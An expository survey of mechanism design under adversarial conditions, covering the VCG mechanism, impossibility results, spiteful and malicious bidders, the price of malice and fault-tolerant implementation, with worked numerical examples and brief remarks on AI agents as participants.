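# Mechanism design against adversaries: what it has achieved and whether its limits apply to interacting AI agents

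## What mechanism design guarantees, and on what assumptions

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules under which self-interested participants, each with private information, produce a good outcome. It covers auctions, voting systems, procurement tenders and tax schedules. Game theorists ordinarily take the rules of a game as given and work out how people will play, whereas mechanism designers start from a desired outcome and look for rules that lead to it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz founded the field with papers in 1960 and 1972, taking up Friedrich Hayek's argument that the central task of an economy is to use knowledge scattered among its members. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who built much of the theory that followed.

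The main results of mechanism design are theorems, which typically assume that participants are selfish in a predictable way and act alone, and that everyone follows the rules. Real auctions and elections also attract people who conspire, bid under several names, pay others to misbehave, or want to do damage. How much of the theory still holds when such people take part? The question now applies to AI systems as well as to people and firms. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the arrival of learning AI systems, as both participants in mechanisms and designers of them, to 2023.

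### Types, payments and three standards of success

A mechanism has participants, numbered 1 to $n$, and a set of possible outcomes: who gets the painting, whether the town builds the bridge. Each participant privately knows something about itself that bears on the decision, above all how much each outcome is worth to it. Economists call this private knowledge the participant's type. In the version of the theory with money, which Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, sets out from the beginning, participant $i$ attaches a value $v_i(a)$, in units of currency, to outcome $a$. If $i$ also pays $p_i$, its utility is

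$$u_i = v_i(a) - p_i .$$

This assumption excludes, for example, a bidder with a fixed budget or one who enjoys seeing a rival overpay.

A mechanism is a set of rules that specifies which messages each participant can send, whether reports or actions, and how those messages determine the outcome and payments. In a *direct* mechanism, each participant's message is a claimed type ("the painting is worth 10 to me"), which may be false.

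Whether a mechanism works depends on how one expects participants to behave, and the theory has three main standards for that.

In a Nash equilibrium, each participant correctly predicts what the others will do and chooses the best response. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that formal justifications of this idea usually assume that participants know everything relevant about each other. Under that assumption, the designer can ask three or more participants to describe the whole situation, including the others' types, and ignore a single dissenter from a consensus. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium because nobody can change the result alone. Unfortunately, everyone telling the same lie is also a Nash equilibrium for the same reason.

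Bayesian equilibrium requires less knowledge. Each participant knows its own type and the probabilities of the others' types, and does what is best on average. Nisan works through a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the second bids half its value, a bid of $x$ from the first (up to 1/2) wins with probability $2x$. A first bidder with value $a$ therefore expects to gain $2x(a-x)$, which is largest at $x = a/2$. If both halve their values, neither can expect to do better by changing its bid, and the item goes to whoever values it more. But this result depends on the assumed probabilities, so a bidder with different beliefs about the rival may have reason to bid something else.

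A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do, so a participant who has one does not need to consider the others' types, beliefs or rationality. This is the most demanding of the standards. It is also the most attractive when some participants may be hostile, because an honest participant still has reason to be honest when others behave oddly.

A direct mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice. Write $f$ for the function that picks the outcome and $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$. Under the dominant-strategy standard, incentive compatibility means that for every true $v_i$, every false $v_i'$ and every $v_{-i}$,

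$$v_i\big(f(v_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(v_i', v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}).$$

In the Bayesian version, the inequality only has to hold on average over the others' types. Maskin and Sjostrom argue that designers should choose a standard that suits the mechanism and its setting, not whichever one lets them prove their theorem. They concede that this is hard to make precise, and note that in experiments even the labels of the strategies affect how people play.

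### The revelation principle

A designer could choose from an enormous range of rules, including sealed bids, open outcry and several rounds of haggling. The revelation principle lets the designer consider only incentive-compatible direct mechanisms, because for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is one with the same outcomes.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's prize, gives a short proof, roughly as follows. In an equilibrium of any mechanism, a participant of type $t$ sends the message $m(t)$. In a new mechanism, participants report types instead. For each reported type $t'$, the operator works out the message $m(t')$ which that type would have sent, applies the old rules to these messages, and carries out the result. A participant of type $t$ who falsely reports $t'$ gets exactly what sending $m(t')$ would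 have brought under the old rules. If that were better than the result of sending $m(t)$, then $m(t)$ would not have been an equilibrium choice. So honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism.

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives an example in which a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between. A seller with value 0 can expect 30 from honesty, since the price is equally likely to be 10 or 50. Claiming 80 instead loses the sale to the low-value buyer but raises the price to 90 for the high-value buyer, for an average of 45. Splitting the difference is therefore not incentive compatible. It does have an equilibrium in which the seller always claims 80 and the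 buyer tells the truth. The corresponding honest mechanism ignores the seller's report and trades at 90 only if the buyer reports 100, so neither has a reason to lie. But a seller with value 0 still never sells to a buyer with value 20, because the revelation principle reproduces the equilibrium's outcomes without improving them.

The revelation principle is mainly useful for finding the best mechanism and for proving that a goal is impossible. A designer can search only the mechanisms in which participants do best by reporting honestly, because the best of these is as good as any other mechanism. If none of them reaches a goal, no mechanism can.

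The principle guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium, though. Novikov distinguishes partial implementation, where at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome, from stronger requirements that cover every equilibrium. The difference matters in a double auction, where a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, some as good as incentives permit and others that realise no gains from trade.

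### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The best-known positive result starts from an auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

The first bidder could not do better with a different bid. A bid of 9 or 20 would also win at a price of 8, while a bid of 7 would lose the painting and the gain of 2. The second bidder could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8. The third would pay 10 for something worth 5. None of this depends on the others being honest. Ausubel and Milgrom explain in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that a winner's bid never affects the price, only whether the bidder wins, so a bidder who bids the true value wins exactly when the price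 is worth paying.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s to public decisions, and the general version is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG mechanism. The operator chooses the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each participant

$$p_i = \max_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the highest total value the others could get without $i$, and the second is the total value they get with $i$ present. The difference is the loss that $i$ causes them. In the painting auction, the other two bidders could get 8 without the first bidder but get 0 with that bidder present, so the first bidder pays 8. Removing the second or third bidder would not change what the others get, so those two pay nothing.

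Honesty is a dominant strategy because it leads the operator to maximize $i$'s own payoff. That payoff, $i$'s value minus the payment, is $v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$ minus a term that $i$ cannot influence. The sum is the total value to everybody, counting $i$'s true value and the others' reported values. The operator chooses $a^*$ to maximize the total of the reported values, which equals this sum when $i$ reports truthfully.

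When no outcome has a negative value for anyone, VCG also satisfies individual rationality, which means an honest participant never does worse than by staying out. But it does not balance the budget. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total is 120, so the town should build it. Under VCG each resident pays the part of the cost that the other two valuations leave uncovered, so they pay 30, 20 and 10. The town collects 60 and is 40 short. Nisan shows that no mechanism of this kind that always makes the efficient choice and never leaves an honest participant worse off can recover the cost.

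Under weak conditions, VCG is the only direct mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. Ausubel and Milgrom prove this in a version of a theorem from 1979. A designer who objects to some feature of VCG therefore has to give up one of those three properties, and in practice designers often do. Ausubel and Milgrom call uses of Vickrey's design "rare at best" and attribute this to weaknesses that include very low revenue for the seller.

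### What selfishness alone rules out

Two impossibility results apply even when no participant wants to harm another. The first, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns decisions without money. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, each of them can win, and participants may rank them in any order. Then the only rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets its favourite. Under other rules, tactical voting can pay off. For example, a voter who likes $a$ best but knows it will not win may vote for $b$ to keep out $c$. VCG escapes the theorem only because it restricts the preferences participants can have, assuming that they all take the form of value minus payment.

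Even with payments, some goals are out of reach. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have a private value and the two ranges overlap, no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade while leaving both free to walk away and taking no outside subsidy. In Myerson's small example, the seller's value is either 0 or 80 and the buyer's is either 20 or 100. Under the mediator's best plan, an eager seller (value 0) and an eager buyer (value 100) trade at 50. When only one side is eager, the mediator sets the price at the reluctant side's value and cancels the trade one time in six. The risk of cancellation keeps an eager trader from pretending to be reluctant, but it means the pair misses a worthwhile trade in one case out of twelve. VCG would complete every worthwhile trade, but it would charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's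 value, so a third party would have to fund the difference.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Malicious participants and conspiracies create problems beyond these limits. The theorems above remain true, but these problems violate their premises, most of which are easy to overlook because they are part of the definitions. The following sections drop the seven most important premises in turn.

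- Preferences are of a known kind. The designer does not know anyone's type but does know what sort of thing a type is, and expects participants to act on it. Small departures already do damage. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a bidder who values each of two radio licences at 1 billion dollars but can bid at most 1.2 billion in all. Depending on what a rival does, this bidder's best offer for a single licence is either below 400 million or above 800 million, so it has no dominant strategy. A malicious participant, one whose preferences are unknown to the designer and may include doing harm at its own cost, is much further outside the theory.

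- Participants deviate alone. The inequality that defines incentive compatibility changes one report and holds all the others fixed. It has no bearing on two participants who change theirs together.

- Each participant has one identity. The VCG payment is the loss that a participant causes the others, and the operator can compute it only by knowing who the others are.

- The operator keeps the rules. Myerson assumes a trustworthy mediator who hears each side in confidence, and a leak is enough to spoil the result. Under the best plan in his trading example, a seller with value 0 who found out that the buyer had reported 100 would claim 80, and expect about 67 where honesty brings 50.

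- Nobody outside adds payments. The term $p_i$ covers what the mechanism charges or pays. A bribe from a third party appears nowhere in the formula.

- Participants can do only what the rules list. VCG gives the right incentives for bidding among a fixed set of bidders, but as Ausubel and Milgrom show, it distorts an earlier decision that no bidding rule covers, namely whether two of them should merge before the auction.

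- Payments can be large enough to matter. Myerson considers a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. One who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time and pockets a private benefit of 30. If the manager puts up collateral $A$ and forfeits it on failure, the reward for success that just secures diligence is $120 - A$, which leaves the investors an expected profit of $A - 40$. With a manager who has less than 40 to lose, they cannot afford to buy good behaviour.

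These premises support an incentive guarantee, which is a proof that participants with the assumed preferences will choose to follow the rules. Robust safety is a stated bound on harm that holds whatever a stated class of participants does. If the third bidder in the painting auction, who values the painting at 5, bids 1,000 out of a grudge, that bidder wins, pays 10 and ends up 5 worse off. The painting goes to the person who values it least, and the first bidder loses a gain of 2. The incentive theorem still holds, because it covers only bidders who care about value minus payment, but it does not rule out this outcome when a bidder has other motives. The auction does guarantee that an honest bidder never pays more than the painting is worth to that bidder, whatever anyone else bids. This is robust safety, but only against the harm of overpaying.

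Worst-case reasoning within the theory often still assumes that participants respond to incentives. The Russian school of "active systems" that Novikov surveys can rate a set of rules by its "guaranteed efficiency", the designer's result at the worst solution of the game. Even in that solution, every participant pursues the goals that the designer attributed to it.

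## Selfish, spiteful and malicious participants

A selfish participant cares only about its own value minus its own payment, the quantity $u_i$ in the formulas above. A spiteful participant also gains when others lose, but still weighs its own costs. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, describe spite with a weight $\alpha$ on the rivals' gains, so that bidder $i$ in effect maximizes

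$$u_i - \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} u_j .$$

A bidder with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, while one with $\alpha = 1$ would give up a dollar to make a rival lose a dollar.

A malicious participant has unknown preferences, which may include harming others even at a loss to itself. It need not be more hostile than a very spiteful participant, but the designer can assume less about it. If $\alpha$ is known, the designer can calculate how a spiteful bidder will bid, whereas against a malicious bidder the designer can safely promise only what holds for every possible bid. Researchers who want to measure the damage usually study the extreme case of a participant who cares only about the others' losses.

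### One auction and two attacks

Two honest bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 8. The first wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If an attacker who has no use for the item joins and bids 9.99, the first bidder still wins but pays 9.99, and the gain shrinks from 2 to 0.01. The attacker pays nothing. The missing 1.99 goes to the seller, so the total gain from the sale is unchanged.

If the attacker bids 100 instead, the result resembles that of the grudge bid in the painting auction. The attacker wins and pays 10 for an item it does not want, and the first bidder loses a gain of 2. The seller collects 2 more than before, but nobody gets the value of 10 that the item would have had for the first bidder.

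Bidding honestly is still best for both honest bidders, and neither loses money, because both guarantees hold whatever the others bid. Against a bid of 100, for instance, the first bidder could win only by paying 100.

A Bayesian equilibrium is more fragile. In the first-price auction where both bidders bid half their values, a bidder who values the item at 0.7 bids 0.35. If the rival is malicious and always bids 0.4, the first bidder loses an item it could have won for a little over 0.4, so bidding half is no longer the best policy.

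The dominant-strategy guarantee does not cover how much the honest bidder gains, even when every rival is honest. An honest rival who valued the item at 9.99 would have pushed the price just as high. Among selfish bidders, though, a high price means that somebody else wanted the item almost as much, and the item goes to whoever values it most, but neither is certain when a bidder is malicious.

The attacks also differ in cost. Under VCG, a participant who blocks an outcome pays the net benefit that the others lose. In the earlier bridge example, the residents' valuations add up to 120 and the bridge costs 100. Suppose a fourth resident claims that the bridge would do 25 worth of harm. The total falls to 95, below the cost, so the town does not build and the objector pays 20. This is the right result if the harm is real, but a malicious resident can also block the bridge for 20, and the operator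 cannot tell the two apart. The payment deters only malicious residents who value harming the others at less than 20 or who cannot pay, provided the operator can enforce payment.

A participant can harm others at no cost to itself if its false report leaves the outcome unchanged. Suppose the resident who values the bridge at 50 reports only 31. The total is 101, so the town still builds, and this resident pays 30 as before, because the payment depends only on what the others report. The other two now pay 39 and 29 instead of 20 and 10, which removes nearly all of their benefit. In a second-price auction, the price the winner pays is likewise set by someone else's bid. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* (2011) notes that this feature makes the auction incentive compatible but also makes it easy for spiteful bidders to manipulate.

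### How spite changes bids

An attacker can bid 9.99 without risking a loss only if it knows that the top value is 10. If the top value were 9.5, the attacker would win and pay 9.5 for an item it doesn't value. A spiteful bidder who minds losing money therefore has to balance the harm it hopes to do against the risk of winning.

Morgan and colleagues work this out for two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the second bidder is honest and the first has $\alpha = 1$. A bid of $b$ brings the first bidder, on average,

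$$\int_0^{b}(v_1 - v_2)\,dv_2 \;-\; \int_{b}^{1}(v_2 - b)\,dv_2 \;=\; b v_1 + b - b^2 - \tfrac12 .$$

The first integral is what the bidder gains or loses by winning, and the second is the rival's profit when the rival wins. The best bid is $(v_1+1)/2$, which is above the bidder's value unless that value is 1. With a value of 0.4, for example, the bid is 0.7. The bidder sometimes wins at a loss, but raising the rival's price harms the rival enough to make up for it.

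When both bidders are equally spiteful, each also has to allow for the other's overbidding. The equilibrium bids are then

$$b_{\text{first}}(v) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}\,v, \qquad b_{\text{second}}(v) = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,v + \alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

in the first-price and second-price auction respectively. The table gives the bids of someone who values the item at 0.5, along with the seller's average revenue that the formulas imply.

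| Weight on the rival's gain | First-price bid | Second-price bid | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Only the rival's loss matters | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, analysed the same two auctions. They found that bidders in the first-price auction become "more truthful" as they become more spiteful, with bids rising from half their value towards their full value. Bidders in the second-price auction start by bidding their full value and move away from it. The second-price auction also brings in more money whenever bidders care at all about hurting each other but still care about their own profit. The two formats earn the same only if everybody is purely selfish or purely malicious, as in the top and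 bottom rows. Spite increases what bidders pay the seller in both formats.

They also show that the equilibrium bid in the second-price auction does not depend on the number of bidders. Raising a bid slightly makes a difference only when exactly one rival is above it, so a bidder can plan as though that rival were the only one. Bidders with low values overbid most. At $\alpha = 1$, someone for whom the item is worthless bids a third of the highest possible value, while someone with the highest possible value bids their true value, since nobody will outbid them.

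When all bidders are equally spiteful, the one with the highest value still wins, because bids rise with value. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) shows that the bidder with the highest value can lose when some bidders are more spiteful than others. In a second-price auction between a selfish bidder and a spiteful one with $\alpha = 0.5$, the selfish bidder bids its true value, and the spiteful bidder's best reply is to bid $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac13$. A spiteful bidder with value 0.4 then bids 0.6, beats a rival who values the item at 0.5, and pays 0.5.

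In laboratory auctions, people bid more than selfish bidders are predicted to in both first-price and second-price formats, and they overbid less in open ascending auctions than in sealed second-price ones. Morgan and colleagues argue that spite explains all three findings. In their model of an open auction, bidders have a reason to overbid only once two remain. Until then, dropping out at one's true value is optimal because someone else will set the price. Risk aversion, the usual rival explanation, fits the first-price data equally well but cannot explain overbidding in second-price auctions. Another possibility is that people overbid in sealed auctions because it rarely loses them money.

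Evidence of spiteful bidding in large real auctions is at most suggestive. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 5G spectrum auction of August 2020, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us", Cellcom's chief executive wrote that evening. Cellcom challenged the auction in court and lost. In a Swiss auction in 2012, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom and also received less. Spiteful bidding between firms that will go on competing for customers would be expected to produce such results, but a high price alone does not establish a motive.

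Aradhye and colleagues also asked which rules for selling a single item leave no room for even very mild spite, where bidders put their own payoff first and hurt others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. They required that honesty remain an equilibrium among such bidders and that no honest bidder ever makes a loss. The only rules that qualify are sequences of take-it-or-leave-it offers. The seller fixes an order of bidders and a price for each in advance, and the first to accept gets the item, so nobody's bid can affect anybody else's price. However, the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. If the seller approaches the bidder with value 8 first and asks for 7, that bidder takes an item worth 10 to the other. If the rules must also treat all bidders alike, or ensure that nobody ever outbids the winner, the only option left is never to sell the item. Fixed offers also don't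 stop bidders who will sacrifice their own payoff to hurt others, since a malicious bidder near the front of the queue can pay the asking price to keep the item from everyone behind.

### The price of malice

Outside auctions, computer scientists have tried to measure how much malicious participants add to the harm that selfish ones do to each other. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studies a grid of $n$ computers whose owners each decide whether to pay 1 for anti-virus software. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers connected to it. The owner of an infected computer loses $L$. A computer in a cluster of $k$ connected unprotected computers has a $k/n$ chance of infection, so its owner's expected loss is $Lk/n$. Owners do better to buy the software when this exceeds 1, so in equilibrium no cluster is larger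 than $n/L$.

The malicious computers in this game claim to have the software but do not, so they connect clusters that their neighbours believe are separate.

To define the price of malice, take the worst equilibrium with $b$ malicious computers and add up the costs of the selfish ones only. Divide this by the lowest cost that a fully cooperative group could achieve, and call the largest possible ratio $\mathrm{PoB}(b)$. Then

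$$\mathrm{PoM}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{PoB}(b)}{\mathrm{PoB}(0)} .$$

The denominator is the damage that selfishness does by itself. When the selfish owners do not know that anyone is malicious, and $b < L/2 - 1$, Moscibroda and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the price of malice equals

$$1 + \frac{b^2}{L} + \frac{b^3}{sL},$$

where $s$ is the number of selfish computers. The square has a simple origin. With $b$ well-placed liars, $b+1$ clusters merge into one. The virus is then about $b+1$ times as likely to start in it, and $b+1$ times as many computers suffer when it does.

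For instance, in a 100 by 100 grid with $L = 100$, protecting every second column with the software costs 5,000, and expected infections cost another 5,000. If 20 neighbouring protected columns each contain one liar, 21 unprotected columns are joined. The total cost then rises about fivefold, from 10,000 to about 52,400, although only 0.2% of the computers are malicious.

A designer can often repair a bad selfish equilibrium with taxes or payments. Moscibroda and colleagues point out that this does not work on their malicious players, who respond to no financial incentive, so that the remaining options are to keep them out or keep them few. (In this game, two are always enough to stop the others from ever settling on a choice.)

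The outcome may be different if the selfish owners know about the danger. Suppose each knows $b$ and, being very cautious, assumes that the liars sit in the worst possible places for its own computer. More owners then buy the software, which also protects their neighbours. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the "Fear Factor". However, their theorem shows only that the price of malice is at least about 0.04. The threat of malice could therefore cut costs by a factor of up to 27, but the theorem doesn't prove that it ever cuts them.

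Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, did prove that malice can help. They object to comparing two worst cases, which may come from different networks, and instead follow a single road network as some of its traffic turns malicious. If $D(\varepsilon)$ is the other drivers' average delay when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of traffic is malicious, their price of malice is

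$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{D(\varepsilon) - D(0)}{\varepsilon\, D(0)} .$$

The price of malice can be large. On a network of $m$ parallel roads with links between them, malicious traffic can zigzag through every road and slow everyone down, and the price grows in proportion to $m-1$. On other networks the price is negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call the "windfall of malice".

A simple version of the example has two bottlenecks, one near the start of the journey and one near the end. Each takes time $x/2$ when an amount $x$ of traffic uses it. Drivers can avoid either bottleneck with a bypass that takes time 1, or go through both and use a short cut between them. The short cut has two lanes, each taking time $x$ when an amount $x$ of traffic uses it. With one unit of selfish traffic, everyone takes the short cut, half in each lane, and the journey takes $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$.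 Nobody can save time by switching to a bypass, although everyone is slowing the others down at both bottlenecks.

If a tenth of the traffic now turns malicious and winds through both lanes of the short cut, the short cut gets slower. Some selfish drivers then switch to a bypass, each relieving one bottleneck, and every selfish driver's journey takes 1.483. The saving is small here, but its ratio to the malicious share of traffic grows without limit as delays become more sensitive to traffic. This effect is closely related to Braess' paradox, in which slowing down a road can speed up a whole network.

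It would be unwise to count on this, because the attacker in the model is short-sighted and picks the most harmful route given where the others are driving now. An attacker who foresaw their reaction could drive like everybody else, which would leave the delay at 1.5. *Fear in Mediation* examined whether a mediator who recommends actions to the players could exploit the windfall, and proved that no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium in these congestion games.

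### Is malice only an unusual preference?

Game theorists typically argue that players described as irrational or malicious are rational players with unusual utility functions. If so, the theory already covers them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a benign example from the file-sharing network Gnutella. Sharing files there had drawbacks and no reward, and almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet 1% of the sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Perhaps their owners enjoyed providing everyone else with music.

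The reply is correct about game theory in general. Morgan and colleagues, for example, wrote the spite of the bidders above into the utility function and solved for the equilibrium. But Babaioff and colleagues observe that most applied work concerns particular kinds of games, such as auctions and congestion games, in which utilities can take only certain forms. For instance, the proof that honesty is optimal under VCG does not cover a spiteful participant, who also cares about what the others pay and can affect it with a false report.

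A designer could try to widen the range of preferences that the rules allow for, but this quickly leaves few mechanisms to choose from. If the rules only have to allow for participants who harm others when doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff, the only ways left to sell one item are fixed offers in a fixed order. If they have to allow for any ranking of who gets what and who pays what, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies and leaves only dictatorship. There is also a practical difficulty, which Yu (2018) raises in *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*. Real players' utility functions are sometimes too hard to predict or model, and the designer then can't specify which preferences to allow for.

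More seriously, a theory that covers malice does not necessarily protect anyone from it. Suppose the attacker who bids 100 really does value keeping the item from the others at 100. Then the bid is honest, the attacker has the highest value, and the outcome is efficient, but this counts the pleasure of doing harm as a benefit. The victims would want a limit on the harm, and treating malice as a preference does not provide one.

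Halpern gives a bargaining example in which strong incentives to cooperate still don't limit the harm one participant can do to the others. If everyone stays at the table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No individual or coalition gains by leaving, but if one person leaves for some unforeseen reason, everyone else gets 0. Halpern therefore discusses a further requirement, called $t$-immunity, that up to $t$ participants can do anything they like without making the rest worse off.

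Some games have no equilibrium that meets this requirement even for one participant. In an example from Yu, two people each choose between going to the cinema and going shopping. If both go to the cinema, each gets 4. If only one goes shopping, the shopper gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both go shopping, they get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to go to the cinema, but if either person switches to shopping, that reduces their own payoff by 1 and the other's by 3.

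## How many malicious participants a mechanism can tolerate

Computer engineers often promise that a network will work as long as no more than a certain number of its machines go wrong, whatever the faulty ones do. A designer of auctions or voting rules might hope to promise the same about malicious participants. Eliaz (2002) points out in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* that this is harder, because even honest participants can't be programmed to follow the rules as healthy machines are, and do so only if it suits them. The rules therefore have to give honest participants a reason to comply, and produce an acceptable result, whatever a limited number of malicious participants do.

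Eliaz worked out which group decisions can meet both demands. Computer scientists later studied the related question of when a group can do without a trusted intermediary, even if some members conspire and others are malicious.

### Decisions that a few participants cannot overturn

Eliaz calls a participant faulty if it does not act on the preferences that everyone attributes to it. It may have made a mistake, but Eliaz explicitly includes malicious participants who want to stop the designer from reaching the goal. It may also care about something the rules leave out, as in Eliaz's example of an Israeli election in which Arab voters preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak, which helped Sharon. Nobody knows who the faulty participants are or what they will do, only that there are at most $k$ of them.

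Let $g$ be the function that turns everyone's actions into an outcome, and let $a^*$ be the actions that the designer recommends. These form a $k$-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if

$$g(a_i^*,\, a_M,\, a^*_{\text{rest}}) \;\succeq_i\; g(a_i,\, a_M,\, a^*_{\text{rest}})$$

for every participant $i$, every alternative action $a_i$, every group $M$ of at most $k$ others, and everything $a_M$ that this group might do. The symbol $\succeq_i$ means that $i$ likes the outcome on the left at least as much. If $k=0$, the group $M$ is empty and this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If $k=n-1$, the group can contain everybody else, so the recommended action has to be a dominant strategy. For values in between, a participant has to trust that most of the others will follow the recommendation, but need not guess which of them won't.

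This addresses incentives but does not guarantee the intended outcome. In a second-price auction, honest bidding is a $k$-fault-tolerant equilibrium for every $k$, yet one malicious bidder can still outbid the person who values the item most. Eliaz therefore also requires that whenever at least $n-k$ participants play their equilibrium actions, the outcome is one that the designer's goal prescribes. In the terms used here, this second requirement is robust safety against up to $k$ participants.

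Eliaz proved that a designer can achieve this for any goal with two properties, provided that there are at least three participants and

$$k < \frac{n}{2} - 1 .$$

One faulty participant therefore requires a group of at least five, and two require at least seven.

One of the properties is no veto power, which means the goal must allow any outcome that all participants, or all but one, rank first. The other is $k$-monotonicity, which applies when the goal allows outcome $c$ under one set of preferences but not under another. There must then be an alternative $b$ and a group of at least $k+1$ participants, more than could be faulty, who all like $c$ at least as much as $b$ under the first set, and at least one of them must prefer $b$ under the second.

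For example, suppose a rule for three people accepts any option that at least one of them ranks first. One person ranks $a$ first and $b$ second, and the other two rank $b$ first and $a$ second, so both options are acceptable. If the first person switches to ranking $b$ first, $a$ is no longer acceptable. Nobody else preferred $a$ to $b$, so the change depends on one person alone, and the rule is not 1-monotonic. Dictatorship fails for a similar reason, since the dictator may be the faulty participant.

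The mechanism in Eliaz's proof can be illustrated with seven participants, up to two of whom may be faulty. Each participant announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number.

- If at least five agree on the preferences and on an outcome that the goal prescribes for them, that outcome happens.
- If exactly four agree, their outcome still happens unless the other three all propose the same alternative, and the preferences announced by the four imply that none of the three would gain from it. In that case the alternative happens.
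- Otherwise, whoever named the largest number gets the outcome they announced.

Two malicious participants cannot upset an agreement among the five honest ones. But if everyone is telling the same lie, three dissenters can expose it. At least one of them must be honest, and they are credible because they are asking for something that would not benefit them if the majority were telling the truth. The last rule makes disagreement unstable, since participants who don't get their way will want to name a larger number. The bound on $k$ ensures that the $n-k-1$ who agree always outnumber the $k+1$ who dissent. With six participants and two faulty, each side would have three.

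Choosing by the largest number is impractical, but Eliaz also gives simpler rules for particular cases. In one, a group awards a prize such as an apartment. Each member most wants to win it, would otherwise like it to go to the person who values it most, and would rather nobody got it than an undeserving member. With seven members, the prize goes to anyone named by at least five. If only four name the same person, the other three can redirect the prize, but only to someone other than themselves.

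### What the participants have to know

Eliaz's theorem makes the strong assumption that the participants know each other's preferences and only the designer does not. The others know what a malicious participant would ordinarily want, but not that the participant wishes to do harm. Eliaz shows that the results also hold if the faulty participants' preferences are unknown, but then all the others must share the same preferences. Neither version applies to a sealed-bid auction among strangers.

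Everyone must also know the bound $k$. If it is too low, the group is unprotected. Eliaz notes that setting it too high can also be a problem, because a mechanism that works for $k$ faulty participants may not work for $k-1$. A bound is easiest to justify when participants fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model.

A shared lie is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium under this mechanism, so people who are sure that nobody is faulty could keep telling it. It is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium, because a participant who suspected that two others would dissent might want to join them. Eliaz argues that people will not settle on the lie, because it is stable only if they guess each other's beliefs about the faulty participants exactly, but concedes that this favours some beliefs over others.

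Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation*, require instead that every ordinary Nash equilibrium lead to a correct outcome. They then consider departures from equilibrium by up to $k$ participants. If these must never change the outcome, a designer can achieve only goals that prescribe the same outcome in every situation. Suppose that certain reports lead to outcome $x$ and that no participant can change this alone. Those reports are then a Nash equilibrium whatever the true situation is, so $x$ has to be correct in every situation.

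Gavan and Penta therefore allow departures to lead to a wider set of "acceptable" outcomes, which may vary with the situation. In their main example, a competition authority wants to open three national markets when demand is medium or high and to keep the existing monopolies when it is low. The firms know the level of demand and would all prefer to keep their monopolies even when it is high. To stop them from jointly claiming that demand is low, the authority could threaten to let one indebted firm go bankrupt. But if demand really is low, one firm's departure from equilibrium could set off the bankruptcy, which is politically unacceptable in that case. The authority therefore has to give up the threat and keep the monopolies when demand is high as well.

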